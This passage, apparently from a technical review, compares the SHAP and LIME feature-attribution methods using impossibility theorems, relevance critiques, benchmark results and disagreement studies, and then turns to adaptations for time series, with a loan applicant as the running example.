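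Neither measure takes the model's output into account, so a poor score may reflect only a sharp cut-off in the model. The scores are also in the units of the attributions, so a method can look more robust simply because its attributions are smaller.

Sampling error can also inflate both scores, because the explainer reruns for every altered row. The benchmark used only 200 perturbed samples per KernelSHAP explanation, on data sets averaging 93 features, so some of the sensitivity it measured may be poor repeatability, which more samples would reduce. Reporting how much the explanation changes between reruns on the unaltered row, as Patel did for binning, would separate sampling error from sensitivity to the alterations.

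### What SHAP cannot tell about local behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution about the effect of changing a feature near the instance. Their two practical questions were whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome (recourse), and whether the output responds at all to a feature the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

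Their theorem covers all attribution methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" is another name for local accuracy. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its effect were explained alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the instance. For any rule that uses only such attributions to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart,

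specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting one that is absent. Both are defined for the worst case over the possible models. No such rule can guarantee better results than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on each.

A model whose only feature is loan duration shows why. Suppose half the background loans run for 12 months and half for 36, and the model gives an applicant who wants 24 months a refusal probability of 0.50. The SHAP value of duration is 0.50 minus the average output at 12 and 36 months. If those outputs are 0.10 and 0.30, their average is 0.20 and the SHAP value is +0.30. It stays +0.30 whether the refusal probability rises, falls or stays flat between 23 and 25 months, because SHAP runs the model only at 12, 24 and 36. Changing the outputs at 12 and 36 months can move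 the SHAP value anywhere from −0.50 to +0.50 without affecting the model's behaviour around 24 months.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. Some background data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine a given local behaviour with many different behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't. Attributions can be wrong even for a very simple class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for the local slope in at least a quarter of cases, under mild conditions on the background.

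The theorem applies only to complete and linear attribution methods, and only to questions about local changes. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarize it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets to test whether the worst case over all possible models is relevant to models that people actually train. For changes of up to 10 percent of a feature's range, they checked whether attributions showed which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. The results were thus not far from the worst case, at least for these networks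 and tasks.

Another reply is that SHAP was never meant to answer these questions. As Kumar and colleagues observed, it explains why an output differs from the average, and the theorem does not show that it does this incorrectly. But people use SHAP for local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. The theorem is a good argument against that inference, and against telling Alice to shorten her loan because its duration has a large SHAP value. A user who wants a more local answer can choose background rows close to the instance. If all of those rows lie within the neighbourhood of interest, the theorem's first assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

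The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME isn't complete. LIME also did better in the experiments, but it drew its samples there from a narrow Gaussian centred on the instance, so the results may not hold for the library's default settings. For tabular data, the default is to sample from the whole training range, so changing the model in distant bins could change LIME's coefficient even if the model's behaviour near the instance stayed the same.

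Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. Suppose the output never changes faster than L per unit of a feature. Then n random checks within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five model evaluations give a 92 percent chance. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 evaluations for a chance of over 90 percent, because the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. That is a third of the number Patel used for one KernelSHAP explanation. To find out whether a shorter loan would help Alice, the lender needs only one evaluation for each duration it would consider.

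### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge SHAP by a standard from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any member would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They proved that for any number of features above two or three, there are yes-or-no functions for which even exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error, give misleading rankings by this standard, for example by placing an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The proofs assume all inputs are equally likely.

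Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with only two features:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The instance is (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. But SHAP gives x1 a value of 0 and x2 a value of 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Adding x1 first raises it to 1, and adding x1 after x2 lowers it from 1.25 to 1, so the two contributions cancel. Adding x2 first raises the output by 0.50 and adding it second does nothing, so its average contribution is 0.25.

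Such failures occur in continuous models as well as in tables of discrete values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes one such continuous model, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

These papers don't apply the test to LIME, but the example can be worked out by hand. If LIME samples the four rows equally often and uses no penalty, its coefficients are (1.5q − 0.5)/(1 + q) for x1 and 2q/(1 + q) for x2. At the documented default width, where q is 0.64, x1 gets 0.28 and the irrelevant x2 gets 0.78. LIME ranks x1 first only if q is below 1/7, which requires a much narrower kernel. The objection therefore also applies to default LIME. This result resembles Amoukou and Brunel's finding that both methods assign importance to features the model uses only in another region.

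*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that relevance and attribution measure different things, because SHAP can give zero to features of paramount importance, contrary to the usual claim that zero means no influence. This is a sound objection to that interpretation of SHAP values, but not to the calculation. The Shapley axioms guarantee zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, and x2 adds something when x1 is absent. The values 0 and 0.25 correctly explain why the output is 1 instead of 0.75.

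For a lender, however, the critics' argument is stronger. A decision tree that splits on x1 first would never use x2 for this applicant, so a letter naming x2 as the main reason would cite a factor the model had not used.

The logical standard also has limits, since it depends on what counts as a changed prediction. If we ignore changes of up to 0.5, keeping x2 at 1 is also sufficient, because the output can then only be 1 or 1.5, so x2 becomes relevant. The standard also treats a feature that matters in one unlikely case the same as one that matters in nearly all cases. The proofs show that misleading examples exist for tables of any size, but not how often trained models produce them.

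Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. Their simplest repair replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the instance's and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, SHAP then assigns 0.5 to x1 and 0 to x2. The same change works for LIME, which assigns them 1 and 0 at any kernel width. For Alice, the repaired methods would explain the refusal itself instead of its probability. In six small decision trees that earlier work had used to illustrate the problem, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 instances, and the repaired version never did. But the repair isn't guaranteed to work, because SHAP can also fail on models that output only 0 and 1.

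A stricter value function assigns a coalition of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The values are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted in Alice's favour, and they no longer divide up her predicted probability. For some types of classifier, computing these values is NP-hard, while ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time.

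The tool nuSHAP approximates these stricter values. For complex models, it checks the guarantee only on a sample of rows, which may be the training data. If a column is continuous, Alice's row may be the only one in the sample with her exact value, so that column alone would seem to guarantee the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues measured the average overlap between the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP, where 1 is a perfect match. It ranged from 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They regard the low overlap as evidence against SHAP, but that follows only if relevance is the right standard for the user's question.

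## Comparative tests on tabular data

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME in 2016 on book and DVD reviews, where it listed over 90 percent of the words their classifiers used. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME with KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all ten features and one that used only three of 100. They tracked the attribution of a single feature as the number of model evaluations grew. KernelSHAP reached the Shapley value with fewer evaluations than an older sampling method, while LIME could converge to quite a different value. This showed that KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values efficiently, but not that LIME was wrong, because LIME's regression is not designed to estimate Shapley values.

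Later comparisons covered more data and more measures, and they often disagree about which method is better. The settings explain much of the disagreement.

### Fifty explanations of the same row

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a toolkit for evaluating linear surrogate explanations. They trained six kinds of classifier on each of four data sets, explained 100 rows per classifier and repeated every explanation 50 times. They measured repeatability mainly by the Jaccard similarity between the lists of the top four or top eight features.

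In their worked example, LIME and KernelSHAP each had 5,000 samples. That is enough for KernelSHAP to try every coalition of 10 features, but not of 15:

| Data set | Features | Coalitions | Did SHAP repeat perfectly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 10 | 1,024 | Yes |
| Heart risk | 15 | 32,768 | No |
| Breast cancer | 30 | about 1 billion | No |
| Arrhythmia | 279 | about 10⁸⁴ | No |

SHAP's lists overlapped slightly more than LIME's on average, but with both methods some rows' lists changed a good deal between runs. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is more stable than LIME only on tables with few features. Alice's 16 features would put her lender just outside that group, unless it evaluated all 65,536 coalitions.

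Explanations were least repeatable for neural networks and support vector machines, which can both learn strongly curved decision boundaries. On the heart data, repeatability tended to fall as the networks became more non-linear, though not steadily. This is expected for KernelSHAP, because its sampling error comes from interactions that an additive surrogate can't reproduce.

LEAF also measures how well the surrogate matches the model around the instance. For one person in the drug data, classified by a random forest, LIME scored 0.76 and SHAP 0.38. The test used the same neighbourhood of random samples to which LIME fits its surrogate, and Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour LIME.

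Another measure finds the smallest change to the row that would bring the surrogate's output to 0.5, then runs the real model on the changed row to see whether its output is also close to 0.5. For the person in the drug data, SHAP did better on this test than LIME, although it matched the model much less closely near that person's row. In another example, chosen because the change worked, a neural network gave a fictional patient a heart risk of 0.81, and changing the three features that SHAP ranked highest lowered the output to 0.49. On the drug data, both methods did poorly on this test for the neural network, the support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

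SHAP's attributions also no longer add up exactly to the model's prediction when only the top few features are listed. The random forest gave the person in the drug data a probability of 0.72, but the surrogate reached only 0.67 with the top four features. A letter giving Alice four reasons would fall short of the prediction in the same way.

### Synthetic data and the effect of correlation

With real data, nobody knows the exact distribution of the absent features given the present ones, so it has to be estimated. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem with XAI-Bench, a test suite that generates data from known distributions. XAI-Bench can therefore use the true distribution to calculate conditional Shapley values and the effects of removing features.

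The table shows results for a neural network trained on a sum of curved feature effects, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features. Conditional SHAP is the shapr method of Aas and colleagues. Remove-and-retrain trains the model again without the highest-ranked features. Monotonicity checks whether the effects of features change steadily as they are added in order of importance.

| Measure | Random weights | LIME | SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
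|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, removing one feature | 0.002 | 0.524 | 0.651 | 0.799 |
| Correlation with conditional Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.711 | 0.810 | 0.930 |
| Monotonicity | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Remove-and-retrain | 0.380 | 0.432 | 0.455 | 0.465 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.036 |

SHAP led LIME clearly on the first two measures and barely on the others. The monotonicity scores are close to those of random weights, so they are weak evidence about either method. Conditional SHAP came first on every row of the table, but the first two measures favored it because they also use conditional replacement.

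Liu and colleagues then made synthetic versions of two real data sets and explained a decision tree on each. On the synthetic wine data, which had 11 features, SHAP scored 0.53 for faithfulness and LIME 0.37, but they tied on infidelity at 0.23. On the synthetic forest-fire data, which had 12 features, SHAP scored 0.57 for faithfulness and LIME 0.45, and the two were nearly tied on infidelity and remove-and-retrain. Conditional SHAP had the highest correlation with the conditional Shapley values on the wine data, at 0.95, but scored 0.55 on remove-and-retrain, below the 0.70 for random weights.

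Faithfulness fell for most methods as features became more correlated. On the linear data, most scored above 0.9 when the features were independent. LIME's score dropped by as much as 90 percent when the correlation reached 0.99.

Part of this fall comes from the test. When features are almost perfectly correlated, the removed feature can be predicted from the rest, so conditional replacement puts back nearly the same value and the output barely changes. A linear model's marginal SHAP values don't depend on the correlation, so even exact values would score worse at a correlation of 0.99 than at zero, although they would still be correct by the definition of marginal SHAP.

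Alkhonini and Fkih (2026), who also used XAI-Bench, reported similar results in a July conference abstract. They found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did, and that LIME was the method most harmed by a growing number of features.

### A benchmark that LIME wins

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite ranking in *OpenXAI*. They compared six attribution methods on one synthetic and seven real data sets, including German credit records and home-equity loan applications. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each data set, and explained each model's predictions for up to 1,000 test rows.

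For the logistic regressions, the model's coefficients served as the true explanation. The table shows how many of the top features each method shared with the coefficients, and how far the output moved when a little noise was added to the features the method ranked highest. Gradient × Input multiplies the model's slope for each feature by the feature's value.

| Logistic regression | Random | SHAP | Gradient × Input | LIME |
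|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans: agreement on top features | 0.149 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.910 |
| Home-equity loans: change in output | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Census income: agreement on top features | 0.188 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.924 |
| Census income: change in output | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.126 |

SHAP scores hardly better than random on home-equity loans, but the choice of coefficients as the standard explains this better than sampling error does. A coefficient is a slope, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the applicant's value is from the baseline. Gradient × Input uses the exact slopes and still scores about the same as SHAP, because it multiplies each slope by the applicant's value for that feature.

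The noise test has a similar bias. Agarwal and colleagues switched off LIME's binning and drew its samples close to the instance, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The test added noise of the same size to the top features. The output's response to such noise depends on the model's slopes, which LIME estimates with these settings. SHAP did somewhat better with neural networks. On diabetes data, the output moved by 0.056 for SHAP's top features, 0.074 for LIME's and 0.034 for random ones.

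Agarwal and colleagues also tested robustness by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to rows. They divided the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the row and reported the result on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. For a logistic regression on the synthetic data, plain gradients scored 2.5, LIME 9.1, SHAP 9.4 and random attributions 11.6. If the logarithms are natural, LIME's and SHAP's explanations changed about a tenth as much as the random attributions did.

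A logistic regression behaves almost identically on two rows that close together, so nearly all of this change is probably sampling error. Dividing it by the tiny difference between the rows makes it look very large. The ranking of the two methods also depends on the model. On heart-study data, LIME scored slightly better than SHAP for the logistic regression (9.0 against 9.6) but much worse for the neural network (26.6 against 16.8).

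Agarwal and colleagues object to synthetic benchmarks such as XAI-Bench because a model may not use the features that generated the labels. If two features are correlated, the model can rely on the one that wasn't used to generate the labels and still predict well. An explanation that reported this correctly would score lower because it didn't match the formula used to generate the labels. The objection is sound for tests that score explanations against that formula, but the XAI-Bench results above come from measures calculated on the trained model.

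### The benchmark of 32 data sets

The broadest comparison so far is *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, a May 2026 benchmark by Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 classification data sets from the curated TabArena collection. The data sets had 748 to 76,000 rows and 4 to 1,776 features.

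The test compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on two groups of rows, those that all three classifiers got right and those that all three got wrong, with up to five rows per class in each group. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 perturbed samples per explanation. LIME used Gaussian noise, ridge regression and a kernel width of 0.1.

Pereira and colleagues sorted the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. The table shows the means for the correctly classified rows. The first measure is the faithfulness estimate. Higher is better in the table, but the paper reverses the sign, so lower is better there.

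| F1 score (%) | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: KernelSHAP | Selectivity: LIME | Selectivity: KernelSHAP | Average sensitivity: LIME | Average sensitivity: KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 1.05 |
| 55–60 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| 60–65 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 65–70 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
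| 70–75 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.11 |
| 75–80 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1.14 |
| 80–85 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| 85–90 | −0.08 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| 90–95 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| 95–100 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1.40 |

KernelSHAP had a higher faithfulness estimate than LIME in every band here, though the difference was very small in the top band. For the misclassified rows, KernelSHAP had the higher estimate in nine of the ten bands. The exception was the top band, where LIME scored 0.50 and KernelSHAP 0.21. LIME's results also varied more between models and data sets than those of the other methods.

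On selectivity, which is measured by removing features cumulatively, the mean scores of LIME and KernelSHAP differed by at most 0.033 in either group. Some of KernelSHAP's lead on faithfulness may therefore be specific to tests that remove one feature at a time.

Pereira and colleagues expected explanations to be better where models predicted well, but mostly found no such link. They suggest that the complexity of the data, particularly the number of features, matters more. That is plausible but hard to tell from their tests, because they used 200 samples for every table. More features therefore meant fewer samples per feature, so a wide table would get noisier explanations even if its model were simple. The accuracy bands also contain different data sets, so a difference between them may have nothing to do with accuracy.

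### Why LIME looked so robust

LIME's explanations were less sensitive than KernelSHAP's to small changes in the row in all 20 combinations of band and group. In the 90–95 band, sensitivity averaged 0.181 for LIME and 1.362 for KernelSHAP, so LIME's explanations changed less than a seventh as much.

However, some of the published sensitivity figures can't be right as they stand. Maximum sensitivity is the largest of the 20 changes measured for each row, so it can't be smaller than their average, and this must remain true after averaging over rows. Four of LIME's results break the rule:

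| Rows and F1 band | Mean of the average changes | Mean of the largest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 50–55 | 0.134 | 0.132 |
| Correct, 90–95 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Correct, 95–100 | 0.374 | 0.344 |
| Wrong, 95–100 | 0.438 | 0.360 |

The paper describes a single perturbation process for both columns, but they must come from different draws or calculations. The 0.181 in the comparison above is one of the affected figures. The discrepancies are too small compared with the sevenfold gap to change the ranking, but the exact figures should be treated with caution.

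The gap has at least two likely causes that have little to do with the quality of the explanations. One is that KernelSHAP used only 200 samples. Four features have 16 possible coalitions, so 200 samples cover them many times over. With 1,776 features, however, the regression has 200 observations for 1,776 unknowns, so countless sets of attributions fit equally well, and the set the software returns depends on which coalitions it drew. The table with 1,776 features is an outlier, and without it the average number of features falls from 93 to under 40. Even so, 200 samples for 40 features is only five per feature, half the ratio Musco and Witter used in the tests where plain KernelSHAP had typical errors of about a quarter.

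Feature ablation removes features, as KernelSHAP does, but involves no random draws, so it offers a rough check on how much this sampling error inflates KernelSHAP's sensitivity score. Its average sensitivity was lower than KernelSHAP's in all 20 combinations, ranging from 0.02 to 0.64, compared with 0.89 to 1.46 for KernelSHAP. This suggests that much of KernelSHAP's score reflected the draws rather than the changes to the row, though the check isn't conclusive because the two methods measure different quantities.

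LIME's narrow kernel is the other likely cause. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature and the weights follow the original LIME formula, exp(−D²/σ²), a typical sample has a weight of about 0.02 with four features and about 10⁻¹⁷ with 40. With 1,776 features, the weight is too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

When the weights are this small, the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. For a linear model with four features, 200 samples and a penalty of 1 (a common default), the coefficients would be no more than about 13 percent of the true slopes, whatever the size of the noise. With 40 features, the limit is about 2 percent. Coefficients this close to zero can't change much when the row changes, so LIME would get an excellent sensitivity score unless the software rescaled the attributions first.

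The problem is worse for two of the three models, the random forest and XGBoost, because their output changes only where a feature crosses one of the trees' cut-offs. There may be no cut-off within a tenth of a standard deviation of the row, in which case a surrogate fitted to that region has no change in output to attribute. This would also explain LIME's low faithfulness estimates, because the test replaces a feature's value with one that may be far away, across several cut-offs. Pereira and colleagues call LIME unreliable with the kernel settings they tested, but they also describe it as the most robust of the three methods.

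LIME was less repeatable than KernelSHAP in Patel's census experiment and on LEAF's ten-feature data. These results don't contradict the benchmark, because the ranking can change with the share of coalitions KernelSHAP samples and the width of LIME's kernel. KernelSHAP tried more than a third of the possible coalitions in Patel's experiment and all of them in LEAF, so it had little or no sampling error. LIME had a much wider kernel than in the benchmark, so its coefficients were large enough to vary visibly.

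### When the measure decides the winner

A single study can also produce conflicting results. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, explained three models on each of several data sets and measured fidelity and a removal-based faithfulness correlation. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a simple model built from the explanation predicts the same class as the black-box model.

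| Data set and model | Fidelity: LIME | Fidelity: SHAP | Faithfulness: LIME | Faithfulness: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Census income, CatBoost | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| German credit, XGBoost | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| German credit, CatBoost | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

LIME had the higher fidelity for all three models on both data sets, and SHAP had the higher faithfulness in five of the six cases. LIME has an advantage on fidelity because the test uses the samples on which LIME fitted its surrogate. SHAP has no surrogate on those samples, so Naretto and colleagues had to build one from its attributions. The faithfulness scores also varied widely between rows. For XGBoost on the census data, the standard deviations were 0.32 for LIME and 0.49 for SHAP, so SHAP's higher average doesn't mean it was better for nearly every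 person.

*ProfileXAI* (2025) compares LIME, SHAP and Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule, on data sets with 13 and 16 variables. It recommends LIME as the best overall balance, and SHAP for users who care more about interactions between features than about stability. Yet people's mean satisfaction was highest with SHAP on both data sets, at 3.9 and 4.1, about 0.2 points above LIME.

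Satisfaction may depend partly on reputation or presentation. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which examines whether language models can judge explanations, reports ratings of five methods. SHAP's rating for faithfulness was 2.23 points higher than LIME's, which was the lowest of the five. These ratings reflect how faithful an explanation appears, so they can't replace a test on the model.

### How often LIME and SHAP disagree

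For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree.

Twenty-four interviewees thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. For a lender explaining the refusal by letter, this conflict matters more than a difference between attributions of 0.30 and 0.50.

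Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. The tabular data were COMPAS records, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and 1,000 German credit records with 20 features each. The methods often disagreed on both datasets. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which have more features to rank, and at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regressions.

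Sampling error can't explain most of this disagreement. For the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions, which makes its attributions exact for the background data used. They increased LIME's sample count to 3,000, where its attributions stopped changing noticeably. Rerunning the methods or drawing more samples would therefore not have made them agree.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with model complexity because each method then fails in its own way to find the true explanation. But the methods may instead measure different things, as in the sickness-score example, where +1 and −3 are both correct. Krishna and colleagues' own image experiment supports this second reading. LIME and KernelSHAP both explained a large neural network using patches that were either present or absent, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. So the methods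 can agree closely even on a complex model when they remove the same units in a similar way.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME doesn't prove that their explanations are right. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) increased the correlation between tyre measurements in synthetic vehicle data and found that the two methods' rankings stayed strongly aligned. With marginal replacement, both methods ignore how absent features relate to present ones, so they can make the same error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of a model's training, so that different explainers describe its predictions alike. This may make the model easier to explain, but the agreement is then no longer independent confirmation.

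### What people do about it

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each person saw five pairs, all for correct predictions of high risk by the COMPAS neural network. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two methods' rankings agreed most. Even so, participants judged in 68 percent of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

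Asked which explanation they would rely on, participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7 percent. In 38 percent of all cases they said that it depended. Their reasons had little to do with the model:

| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a more recent paper | 33% |
| The explanation matches intuition | 32% |
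| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% |

The first reason has some merit because SHAP has a stronger theoretical basis than LIME, but that theory doesn't settle how to treat absent features. The second reason puts plausibility before faithfulness to the model. A lender who followed it would discard the list of attributions that reveals a senseless model.

Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86 percent rely on arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people, which is good evidence that the problem exists but a weak estimate of how common it is.

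### Patterns across the tests

The results conflict less when one sorts them by what the test does to the row, instead of by the name of the measure:

| What the test does | Where | Usually ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces whole features, one at a time | XAI-Bench, the 32 data sets, Naretto and colleagues | SHAP |
| Removes features cumulatively | XAI-Bench, the 32 data sets | Neither |
| Adds a little noise to the top features | OpenXAI | LIME |
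| Compares a surrogate with the model on nearby samples | LEAF, Naretto and colleagues | LIME |

SHAP's lead on the first kind of test is the most consistent result in favour of either method. It held for synthetic and real data, and for both neural networks and tree ensembles. It is also easy to explain, because a SHAP value averages the effects of replacing a feature. LIME's lead on the last two kinds is also unsurprising, because LIME fits a surrogate to nearby samples, and OpenXAI set it to sample unusually close to the row.

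Strongly non-linear models made both LIME and SHAP explanations less repeatable in LEAF, and tended to increase disagreement in the study by Krishna and colleagues. Adding features had similar effects, partly because the number of coalitions grows so quickly with the number of features.

By contrast, which method was more repeatable or robust depended on the settings. KernelSHAP gave identical results on repeated runs with 10 features and 5,000 samples, but not with 15 features. LIME seemed far more robust than SHAP with a kernel width of 0.1 and 200 samples, but much less robust for OpenXAI's neural network on the heart-study data. To predict which method would give Alice the steadier explanation, one would need to know the number of samples, the kernel width, the background data and the model.

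## Time series, event records and text

Order matters in a time series or a text, unlike in the columns of a table such as Alice's loan application. Suppose her lender adds a second model that takes ten daily figures from her bank account, such as the balance and the amount spent, for the last 100 days. Each day is a time step, each of the ten figures is a channel, and each combination of step and channel is a feature, so the input has 1,000 features.

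An exact explanation would require evaluating 2^1000 coalitions. By default, the shap package samples 4,048 of them, about four for each attribution. If the lender divides the 100 days into ten segments and treats everything in a segment as one unit, there are only 2^10 = 1,024 coalitions, and KernelSHAP can evaluate them all. The lender then learns that days 81 to 90 counted against Alice, but not which day or which figure.

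Neighbouring steps also tend to resemble each other. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) points out that Shapley values divide the joint contribution of such features among them, leaving many small attributions. If a low average balance raises Alice's refusal probability by 0.30 and her balance hardly changed, each of the 100 days gets about 0.003. Sampling error could easily hide values that small.

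Changing each time step separately also creates unnatural signals. If the correlation between one day's balance and the next is 0.95, the typical daily change is about 0.3 standard deviations. Drawing each day separately, as LIME may do, raises it to 1.4. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), this kind of noise breaks the dependence between steps, and LIME's explanations can differ drastically from one step to the next even if the model is stable.

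### Segments and windows

Most adaptations of LIME and SHAP therefore use longer stretches of the series as units. *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024) traces the LIME-based methods from LEFTIST, which cuts the series into pieces of equal length, through TS-MULE to LIMESegment. All three work like LIME for images, with segments in place of patches.

Dividing a series into equal pieces can cut a meaningful pattern in two. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) proposes five other ways to place the boundaries. Some use the matrix profile, which records how much each short stretch differs from its closest match elsewhere in the series. The "slopes" rule cuts where that difference changes sharply. Another rule divides the range of values into bands and starts a new segment whenever the series enters a different band.

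Schlegel and colleagues tested these rules on neural networks that forecast air quality from 24 time steps and road traffic from 72. They replaced the steps with the highest attributions and compared the damage to the forecast with that from replacing random steps. A score above 1 means that replacing the highest-attribution steps did more damage. Equal segments worked well on the short inputs, and the slopes rule did better on the long ones. Windows that grow exponentially towards the end of the series scored below 1 on the traffic data with all three networks. The last of these windows covers more than half of a 72-step input, so it gives the least detail about the most recent steps. The results were preliminary and did not include SHAP.

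Sivill and Flach (2022), in *LIMESegment*, asked what the units should be, how to change them realistically and what counts as a nearby series. Their method cuts the series where it detects a change in the character of the signal. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) lists dynamic time warping as one way to measure how near two series are. This distance allows for shifts in time, so two accounts with the same salary payment a day apart would still count as close. LIMESegment handles only one channel, so the lender couldn't use it on all ten of Alice's channels at once.

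WindowSHAP has three versions. The stationary version cuts each channel into equal windows. With 120 hourly steps, grouping every ten steps into one window reduced processor time by 80 percent compared with KernelSHAP. The sliding version divides each channel into the part inside a window and the part outside it, calculates a Shapley value for each part and then moves the window along. The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window and halves any window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold.

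The dynamic version gives detail where the attributions are large, but it can miss effects that cancel. If Alice's spending in one week raised her refusal probability by 0.10 and her spending in the next lowered it by 0.10, a window covering both weeks could have a value near zero and so never be split. Nayebi and colleagues tested WindowSHAP on data from brain injury and critical care patients. They report that it explained the models better than KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP on two measures, but they did not compare it with LIME.

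Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, simplified the sliding version for series with one channel. Each window w has the Shapley value

φ(w) = ½ [f(x) − f(x without w) + f(only w) − f]

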